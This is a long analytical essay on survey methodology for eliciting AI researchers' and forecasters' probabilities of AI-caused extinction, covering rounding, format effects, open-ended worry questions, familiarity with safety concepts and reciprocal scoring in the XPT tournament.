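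The method assumes that people round the same way from question to question and have a more exact number in mind before rounding. Manski and Molinari acknowledge that people may also round because their beliefs are vague. In that case, the interval describes the belief itself. Respondents who would accept any figure between 2% and 8% could have thought hard about AI risk and concluded that no narrower range was justified.

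A small invented example shows how much rounding can affect a median. Suppose eleven people have exact beliefs about the risk, and then all round in the same way:

| Answers | Percentages | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.001, 0.1, 1, 3, 6, 7, 8, 12, 15, 30, 50 | 7% | 12.0% |
| To the nearest 5 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 30, 50 | 5% | 11.8% |
| To the nearest 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50 | 10% | 12.7% |

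The change in rounding doubles the median from 5% to 10%, but moves the mean by less than a percentage point. Changes in belief also affect the rounded median, but only when they move the middle estimate past a rounding threshold. If the middle respondent's estimate had been 8% instead of 7%, the median after rounding to the nearest 5% would have been 10% instead of 5%.

### Tiny beliefs entered as 0% or 1%

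The two most optimistic people in the example think the risk is 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Whether they write 0% or 1%, their answers stay below the middle of the list, so the median doesn't change. If both write 1% instead of 0%, the mean rises only from 12.0% to 12.2%.

In a footnote to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, Grace writes that she would not be surprised if many of the ESPAI answers of 0% and 1% really stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but notes that this is irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean. Even if a quarter of respondents wrote 1% and all of them meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

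The meaning of a zero matters much more if we combine the probabilities using the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. Suppose a quarter of a group answers 0% and everyone else answers 10%. Taken literally, the zeros make the combined estimate 0%. If they stand for 1%, it is 5.7%, and if they stand for one in a million, it is 0.6%. The ordinary mean stays between 7.5% and 7.75% in all three cases. In his analysis of the timing forecasts, Adamczewski considered replacing zeros with a small number, but decided against using the method for a headline result because the choice of number is subjective and greatly affects the answer.

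It would be a more serious problem if respondents entered 5% when they believed the probability was tiny. If about two-fifths of the people in the 5–10% band had meant less than 5%, the 2023 median on the general item would fall below 5%. But even if everybody who answered below 10% had meant zero, the remaining answers would keep the mean above 5%, because 28% × 10% + 10% × 25% = 5.3%. Anyone arguing that researchers consider the risk negligible therefore has to explain the answers of 10%, 20% and 50% as well.

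### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

People who answer 50% may mean "I have no idea" rather than that an event is as likely as not. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many of them have in mind the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which can express that uncertainty. American teenagers, for instance, greatly overestimated their chance of dying in the near future, partly because so many of them answered 50%. In related experiments, Fischhoff, Bruine de Bruin and their colleagues got fewer answers of 50% when people marked a point on a printed scale from 0% to 100% than when they had to supply a number themselves. The printed numbers seem to remind people that they are being asked for a quantity.

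A 50% answer of this kind is close to a non-attitude. The analyst records a strong view about how likely the event is when the respondent has none. If the event has a low probability, these answers also raise the mean, because answers can fall much further above the typical answer than below it.

Fifty-fifty answers should be more of a problem on ESPAI's specific questions, where respondents enter a single percentage, than on the general item, where they divide 100 points among five outcomes and someone with no idea might give each 20%. This could partly explain why the same people gave a mean of 9% on the general item and about 16.6% on the specific questions. To explain the whole gap, about 17% of respondents would have to write 50% on a specific question when they would otherwise have written 5%. That is a lot, since only about a quarter answered above 20% on the general item, but a smaller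 share could explain some of the gap.

*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace 2023) reports that the share of people giving extremely bad outcomes at least 50% on the general item rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Many of them were probably very worried, since there is no particular reason to think that uninformed guessing tripled in six years, and some gave more than 50%, which nobody does to express ignorance. The 9% contributed at least 4.5 points to the 2022 mean of 14%. If all of them had meant "I don't know" and AI Impacts had left them out, the mean would have been at most about 10%.

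Fifty-fifty answers are unlikely to explain the 5% median. When AI Impacts tested the effect of people dropping out, it found that the 45th percentile of the combined answers to the specific questions was also 5%. If 10% of respondents had answered 50%, discarding them all would leave the median at 5%, because the old 45th percentile would become the new median. The 10% median on the control question is more fragile, and removing just 20 such answers would bring it below 10%.

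Other ESPAI results give mixed evidence on whether respondents choose middle answers when they are unsure. AI Impacts asked 299 people how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct, and offered five bands of about 20 percentage points each. "About even chance" attracted 24%, no more than "unlikely" (24%) and hardly more than "quite unlikely" (23%). But labelled bands work like a printed scale, so they may have made respondents less likely to default to the middle. Another question asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, computing power or other inputs. Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that people had misunderstood the question, so clusters of extreme answers can also be a sign of confusion.

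### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The most striking evidence about small probabilities comes from members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, collected it alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament as four months of discussion in which specialists and superforecasters explained their estimates of threats to humanity.

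For comparison, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, recruited through the online platform Prolific, about the same risks. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These estimates were similar to those of people who had spent months on the tournament, where the median for extinction from any cause was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

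FRI then surveyed the same sample again with a different form, which first listed ten events with their odds, including a 1-in-2 chance that a fair coin lands on tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe.

| Event by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as 1 in X | Reduction |
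|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

By comparison, the choice between years and percentages moved ESPAI's date for HLMI by a factor of two.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, suggested an explanation in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thinks that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because few events in their daily lives are that rare. He gave the example of Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then put it at perhaps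 15%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the odds format and the examples at once, so the experiment cannot show which caused the drop. People may associate "1 in X" with lotteries and lightning, and percentages with everyday uncertainties such as elections. The examples alone may also have lowered the answers, since a list that includes very rare events suggests that the event being forecast could be very rare too. A reader commenting on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed separating the two effects by showing one group rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and another group odds for common events only, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on 5. If the format matters most, the second group should give the lower answers.

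Later work by FRI suggests that the examples influenced people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when his team repeated the exercise without the rarest events on the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. He was unsure how to interpret this. These people might be badly miscalibrated, or they might be using the lowest number available to say that the risk is very low.

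On the second interpretation, participants do believe that extinction is very unlikely, but they have no specific number in mind, so the number they give depends on the response format. They express "very unlikely" as 2% or 5% on a percentage scale, and as one in many millions when the question lists freak events for comparison. This fits the distinction between retrieving an answer and constructing one, except that people may retrieve the judgment and construct only the figure.

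The lower figures may be no more accurate. Half the participants put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 in 15 million or less, which is lower than the chance of a random newborn becoming president. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, that is about one chance in a billion per year. Mammal species typically last roughly a million years, so a rate that low would need a very good argument, and nobody gave one. Participants seem to have used the examples to class extinction as an extraordinary event without checking what the number implied.

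### Whether researchers would do the same

As of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had run the experiment only on the general public, not on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, replying to comments on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect in both groups. The employee argued that the experts in the tournament mostly had considered views already and that superforecasters are more fluent in probability. The reader who had raised the issue agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. A drop of four orders of magnitude among experts would be a hundred times smaller than the public's and would still turn 3% into about 1 in 300,000.

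ESPAI respondents probably fall between the two groups. They have quantitative training, and many use probabilities in their work. But about 23% had given smarter-than-human machines little thought, and the respondents, unlike the tournament's experts, did not spend months on the questions. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to their respondents, and suggest that expertise and training might reduce it.

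In the *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who write 5% mean something much smaller. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels they should enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. This is a strong argument about people who have a number in mind. If the quartiles are what they appear to be, it also fits the researchers' answers, since about a quarter of them wrote 1% or less on the broad question, and some people who saw the 100-year question went as low as 0.1%. The argument is weaker for someone with only a vague sense that the risk is low. FRI's participants gave a median of 5% for extinction, yet most of them must have been willing to write something far smaller when the form changed.

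Grace also asks whether 10% would mean less than 2%, and what 50% would mean, if 5% meant less than 1%. It would be strange if all of these were confused attempts to enter minuscule numbers, or if the true answers included many above 10% but few around 5%. This is probably her best argument, because so many respondents gave high answers. It rules out the simple explanation that people who thought the probability was tiny rounded it up to 5%. But respondents could still be treating the percentage scale as a scale of concern, on which 5% means slightly worried, 20% means worried and 50% means very worried. Khan's 15% would be an example. The answers would then put researchers in roughly the right order without showing how likely any of them thinks extinction is.

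As of October 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, which she called extreme and surprising. She adds that even if the effect proved common among people with quantitative training, it would still be unclear whether answers prompted by lists of rare events are more reliable than ordinary ones. Both points are fair, and Karger's account of people picking the lowest number on offer supports the second. But they are better reasons to think the 5% is accurate than to think it is a considered belief. If changing the form of the question could move researchers' answers by even a factor of 100, neither number would be a settled view, whichever was closer to the truth.

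Finally, she argues that researchers who have thought more about AI risk should have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, yet theirs are no lower than other researchers'. But people may think more about AI risk because they are already worried about it, and reading about it does not necessarily involve comparing it with rare events such as lightning strikes.

Taken together, the replies make it unlikely that most researchers privately think the risk is one in millions. A researcher who has thought about the subject and writes 10% or 20% probably does consider extinction or disempowerment a real possibility. The replies give much less reason to think that people who write 5% would reject 1% or 0.5%, and their answers determine the median.

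### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

Psychologists have known for decades that judgments of tiny probabilities are unstable. According to Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people in most situations treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but give it too much weight when someone asks them to think about it. If so, ESPAI's extinction questions may raise respondents' concern by asking them to think about such an event.

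FRI planned to test how well skilled forecasters handle such numbers when they have a good incentive to be accurate. It would check whether their judgments contradict one another, and test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. It was also trying a technique from the study of perception, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning, instead of naming a probability. A series of these comparisons can narrow down the answer without anyone having to choose between 0.01% and 0.001%.

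This approach has a weakness if people misjudge the risk from lightning. A reader responding to FRI and Morris suggested asking first for a rough order of magnitude, such as one in tens, hundreds or thousands, and then for a more exact figure within that range. The same reader proposed showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. Someone who put the risk from all pandemics at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% would see that they had attributed four-fifths of the risk to natural pandemics. ESPAI respondents could similarly see that they had given extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than all extremely bad outcomes.

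Examples can also raise an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she first guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer is around 1 in 50,000. One case is weak evidence, and he said nobody yet knew whether examples help on average, or even whether careful thought produces more accurate answers than a quick guess on this kind of question.

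Researchers can use questions about known causes of death to measure which methods of asking work. Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking about events with low and medium probabilities. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether the result would hold. Going from lightning to human extinction by AI would also be a big step, because only lightning has a record of past deaths. Karger hopes to narrow the gap with questions in between, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning in 50 years' time.

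For ESPAI, a simpler experiment would be useful even without a true answer to check against. AI Impacts could randomly assign researchers to answer in percentages or odds, and give half of each group examples. The examples should cover the whole range, from coin tosses to lightning strikes, so that no part of the scale looks like the expected answer. After answering, each person would see their number in the other format and could revise it. If most of those who wrote 5% kept their answer after seeing it as "1 in 20", and the odds group gave similar answers, the 5% would look much more like a belief. If many of them changed "1 in 20" to "1 in 1,000", the median would mainly reflect how people fill in a percentage box.

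## What researchers say in their own words

All the extinction estimates so far come from questions that mentioned extinction. An open question, which people answer in their own words, can show whether researchers raise the subject without a prompt. In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked several thousand researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team's first findings appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account of the written answers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and found that only 3.4% were about existential risk.

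Karanam, the team's main coder, stated the conclusion in a title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. If that is right, ESPAI's median of 5% looks more like a result of asking the question than a belief researchers held.

### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, to take an unpaid survey. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260, or about 4% of those invited.

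AI Impacts compares that 4% with ESPAI's 15% in 2023, although the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. If only people who finished are counted, the rates are about 5% and 14%. AI Impacts also objects that the UCL team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and does not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. The team kept only people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which may explain the exclusions. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that the respondents partly selected themselves, but nobody knows whether this made existential risk more or less common in the answers.

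The two surveys also sampled different populations. ESPAI's respondents had published at leading AI venues, while the UCL sample includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that ESPAI leaves out the main AI ethics conferences. The UCL survey probably reached more of the researchers who publish at those conferences, and they may be more likely to name a present harm.

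Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote something in the box. Topic-modelling software proved unhelpful, so the team sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team revised them. The final scheme had 51 codes, and each answer could be given up to three. The table shows the six most common specific worries (excluding a catch-all code for general societal impacts) and the five codes closest to ESPAI's extinction questions.

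| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk comes sixteenth in the full list, but its rank depends on how finely the team divided the subject. ESPAI's questions also cover disempowerment and loss of control. Between 4.0% and 8.4% of the UCL answers fall under existential risk, disempowerment, or alignment and control, depending on how many received more than one of these codes. At the top of that range, the combined category would rank just behind misinformation. Adding advanced AI and unspecified safety fears raises the maximum to 12%. Some answers about malicious use may also have concerned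 catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, but most researchers named something else under any grouping of the codes.

### A first worry and a full list of worries

The same respondents also chose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, and could pick more than one. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% chose misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% cybercrime. In the open question, only 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy. Most respondents chose misinformation when they saw it on a list, so the low figure in the open question doesn't mean that the rest are unconcerned about it.

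The open question measures salience, or how readily a worry comes to mind. Each respondent gives only one worry, so if everybody had the same ten worries and felt them equally strongly, each worry would get about 10% of the answers. Recent events also affect which worries come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman's theory implies. The survey was open during a British general election and an American presidential campaign, which may have led more respondents to name misinformation. One respondent wrote about fake videos influencing how people vote.

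A list has the opposite weakness, because it prompts people with things they might not have thought of and discourages them from mentioning anything else. In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,345 people rated eleven worrying scenarios, and Grace and colleagues report that only 115 added one of their own. The list did not include hype or poor public understanding, although UCL respondents mentioned each more often than existential risk. The attitude behind those two worries does appear elsewhere in ESPAI, where 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

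The order of concerns is fairly similar in the two surveys, but the share of researchers expressing them differs widely. In ESPAI, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh of the eleven scenarios, yet more than 30% gave it one of those two ratings. In both surveys, researchers seem to worry more about misinformation than about runaway AI, but many more of them express concern about runaway AI when asked about it directly.

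### Whether silence means a lack of concern

The fact that 3% named existential risk first therefore doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about it. A person can sincerely believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still name job losses first, because they think those are nearly certain and already beginning. They can also be optimistic about AI. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes of HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

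O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. The answers to their closed questions make this doubtful, because 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some may have had something modest in mind. But even among those who thought it inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Expecting very capable machines doesn't seem to make researchers think first of the dangers.

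A better argument for the sceptical conclusion starts with the size of the harm. If everyone died or permanently lost power, people would lose almost everything they care about, and it is hard to see how fake news could be worse than even a 5% chance of that. If people worried in proportion to probability times harm, nearly everyone who thought the risk was 5% would name it. In ESPAI, 58% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, so most of the UCL answers should have been about extinction.

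People worry more about things that are near, vivid or within their power to change, and ESPAI respondents appear to separate importance from urgency. The survey presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Grace and colleagues report that 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

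The argument is still somewhat persuasive. Someone who had worked out what a 5% risk of extinction would mean for themselves and their children would probably find it hard to rank it below bad customer service or hype. The UCL answers suggest that most researchers who would write 5% have not worked this out. They may believe the risk is real without having thought much about it.

Researchers with much higher estimates might be expected to mention the subject first, and the numbers are consistent with that. In the 2023 ESPAI, 10% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25% or more, which is close to the 8% to 12% at the top of the range for the related UCL codes. The match could be a coincidence, since the samples differ and nobody has both answers from the same people.

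Some UCL respondents not only left out extinction but played down fears of that kind. One, who mainly feared the people who use AI, added, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". Another complained that people treat AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Explicit rejections like the first are much better evidence that respondents are unconcerned than their not mentioning extinction. The coding scheme has no category for such rejections, so their number is unknown.

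### What a prompt can add

Asking for a probability can create a view as well as reveal one. For example, a researcher who has never connected AI with extinction might find the idea not completely ridiculous and enter 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues make a related criticism of ESPAI, arguing that asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of what is worrying.

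People don't necessarily think harder when they write a sentence than when they type a number. Karanam found that many people worried about misuse but few described a particular use, so it was often unclear who would do what to whom. One typical answer called AI a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", which is true of almost any tool. Such an answer may be as much a stock response as putting the chance of extinction at 5%. The open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but their answers don't show whether they have examined a worry or are repeating a phrase they have often heard.

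Earlier questions can also affect how people answer open ones. Pew Research Center asked Americans who had already rated the risks of AI as high to explain why, and 18% mentioned misinformation while 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. The UCL researchers mentioned misinformation more than twice as often as alignment and control. The comparison is loose because Pew surveyed the public and its control category includes slow regulation. But asking only worried people for their reasons will produce a different mix of answers from asking everybody for one worry.

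A better test would be to ask the same researchers for several worries about AI in their own words, then for a probability of extinction, and then for the reason behind the number. If most people who answered 5% had already listed extinction or loss of control, the number would probably reflect a view they already held. If few had, and they struggled to give a reason, it would look more like an answer made up on the spot. The question about worries has to come first because researchers who have just estimated the risk of extinction can no longer give an unprompted answer about it.

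### Comments from ESPAI respondents

ESPAI already includes some open questions, which a random subset of respondents see after giving their numbers. AI Impacts read some of these comments and noticed "a number of respondents" mentioning outcomes that were similarly bad or disempowering, as opposed to literal extinction. These respondents had just read a question that mentioned "human extinction", which suggests that they were not mainly estimating the chance of extinction.

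AI Impacts gives no count or examples of these comments, and respondents who meant extinction had less need to explain their answers because the question already mentioned extinction. The comments therefore show that some respondents had other catastrophes in mind, but not how many.

Judging by the UCL answers, those catastrophes might include the concentration of power in a few companies (3.9%) and the loss of human oversight of decisions (1.9%). A researcher who fears that a handful of firms will control everything might give a 10% chance of "permanent and severe disempowerment" in ESPAI. The UCL team would have coded the same fear as power concentration, not existential risk. Part of the apparent conflict between the surveys may come from classifying similar fears differently.

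### Familiarity with the arguments

A researcher who has reflected on extinction has probably come across some of the main ideas about how AI could cause it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several of these ideas. Field had emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship Field had also attended.

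| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem: getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: different goals leading to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: giving AI the aims people would have if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

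Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

Researchers who don't know a term may still have considered the idea. In the same survey, 43% had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard of it, though it means fitting a model by reducing its average error on data, as much of machine learning does. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Some had presumably reached that view without knowing the term, but others may have first met the idea in the survey statement and found it plausible.

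Field describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect self-preservation drives and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. People less familiar with safety concepts leaned towards the tool view. For instance, 41% of people who did not know scalable oversight well agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who did.

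The two camps are less distinct than this suggests. The strongest correlation between familiarity with a safety concept and any of these beliefs was −0.30, so familiarity with any one concept accounts for at most about 9% of the variation in answers. Field's chart marks correlations as small as 0.10 as statistically significant, but with 111 people a correlation needs to be about 0.19 to qualify. Academics' average answers on all three tool beliefs were also close to the middle of the five-point scale. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09.

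A few safety researchers could account for a sizeable part of the pattern. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is three or four people. If all ten safety researchers were in that group and none thought we could always turn AI off, then roughly a quarter of the rest of the group thought so, and the gap would shrink from 26 percentage points to about 16.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Scepticism could also be the reason some people are unfamiliar with the research, and the direction of causation is similarly unclear for self-reported thought in ESPAI. If Field is right, many low estimates are not considered judgments, and neither are many estimates of 5%, since people who barely know the arguments gave those too.

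Agreement with a general statement also depended heavily on whether it expressed concern or skepticism about risk. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both. The two statements are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but a journalist could give very different impressions of the same people by reporting only one of the two results.

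Field also asked people to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and published some of the replies. One person wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the danger lay in "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and growing inequality, rather than in rogue AI. Both gave a reason for their view, which people don't have to do when they give a percentage. The first would probably put the risk of extinction very low, and the second might give a high figure for disempowerment. Either number would reflect more thought than a 5% from someone who could not explain it.

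## Forecasts made for prizes and on standing panels

Forecasting tournaments try to get people to think harder than surveys do by making them explain their forecasts and paying them for accuracy. The 2023 ESPAI paid respondents the same $50 however carefully they answered. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that reporting a belief accurately takes effort, and people who gain nothing from that effort have no financial reason to make it.

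### What payment can do

When an event's outcome will soon be known, organisers can pay forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula that earns people the most on average when they report what they believe. A common rule, based on squared error, could pay $1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²), where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects to earn $1,000 × (p − q)² less than if they had reported q.

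This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody can collect if x = 1. A forecaster who cares only about money they can spend will consider only the payment if x = 0, which is $1,000 × (1 − p²) and is highest at p = 0 whatever they believe. Lehmann makes the same point about someone estimating the chance that the firm paying them will go bankrupt. Outcomes short of extinction still involve a long wait, and a reward in 2100 means little to most adults today.

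Even prompt payment gives people little incentive to be precise about small probabilities. Under the formula above, a person who believes a risk is 5% and writes 1% loses only $1.60 on average, out of a possible $1,000. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists this among ten challenges for tournaments on the subject. The scoring rule has to reward fine distinctions between tiny probabilities, and the answer form has to let people express them.

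### Reciprocal scoring

For distant events, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another well-informed group. Suppose five skilled forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 4%, 9% and 30%, a median of 4%. Three people on another team predicted medians of 3%, 8% and 20%, so they missed by 1, 4 and 16 points. The first earns the most, and the organisers can pay all three the same day. The third earns the least, even though that person may understand the danger best.

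The method depends on what people expect the other team to do. If they expect it to study the question and answer honestly, its median is a good stand-in for the truth, and the best way to predict it is to study the question too. But if everyone expects everyone else to write 5% because a famous survey reported that number, writing 5% also pays best and takes no thought. Both are equilibria, meaning that nobody can earn more by changing only their own answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive, so that the only equilibrium left is the one where people study the question.

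Rewarding agreement can also discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann describes a game where two players label a picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", since the other player probably won't know the species. Likewise, an AI researcher with an unusual reason to fear AI does better to ignore it when predicting what other people will say. Scoring answers against a group's median instead of one partner's answer reduces this problem, because the group may know much more than any one member.

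The best evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from a randomized trial that Lehmann reviews. Its organisers recruited 1,284 people on Prolific for ten forecasting tasks and assigned them to no accuracy incentive, a proper scoring rule or reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no incentive. However, people in that group had to predict superforecasters' forecasts, which they may have assumed would be close to the truth. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about two ordinary groups predicting each other. Lehmann also cites work on low-probability events by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, who found that a related method improved accuracy about as much as scoring against real outcomes did.

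Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check and concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most of the methods are so complicated that respondents can't tell how their answers affect their pay, and an incentive people don't understand can't do much to make them careful or honest.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

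FRI used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (The summary that Hadshar wrote with FRI swaps these two numbers, but its table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.) Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

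The organisers asked applicants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks, or at least 36 to 48 hours in total, and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Someone who divided this time evenly among the tournament's 172 questions would have spent 13 to 17 minutes on each, about as long as the median ESPAI respondent spent on the whole survey.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and then worked in teams, with superforecasters and experts exchanging arguments in the later stages. They had to write detailed rationales, and FRI gave prizes for good ones. It intended its prizes to reward rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, not ones that were merely persuasive.

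For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and their reciprocal score depended on those predictions. A person could put the risk of extinction at 30% without hurting their score, as long as they correctly predicted that others would give lower numbers. This protected people with unusual views, but it did not directly reward the quality of the extinction estimates that people now quote.

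About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. The published medians cover nearly all the superforecasters and AI experts who took part, so they seem to include the last forecasts of people who left early. One participant recalled that superforecasters and experts began to exchange views only after months of work, when the organisers no longer required people to post. Some expert forecasts may therefore reflect much less debate than the tournament's length suggests.

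Hadshar gives these medians for AI risk:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Although forecasts moved between the stages, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the course of the tournament, and the groups' final medians for extinction by 2100 still differed by a factor of eight. An estimate that people still hold after months of disagreement passes one test of a considered belief.

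The superforecasters' answers also fit together better than ESPAI's. Their medians for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 were 2.13% for AI, 4% for nuclear weapons, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for natural causes other than pathogens. These add up to about 8%, close to the median of 9.05% on a separate question about all causes, though medians don't have to add up exactly. In ESPAI, extinction or disempowerment got a higher mean than all extremely bad outcomes together.

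Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the top fifth of scorers in each group, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is weak evidence that low estimates are more accurate. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people, and people who share the majority's view can predict it more easily. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known and debated for years. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates.

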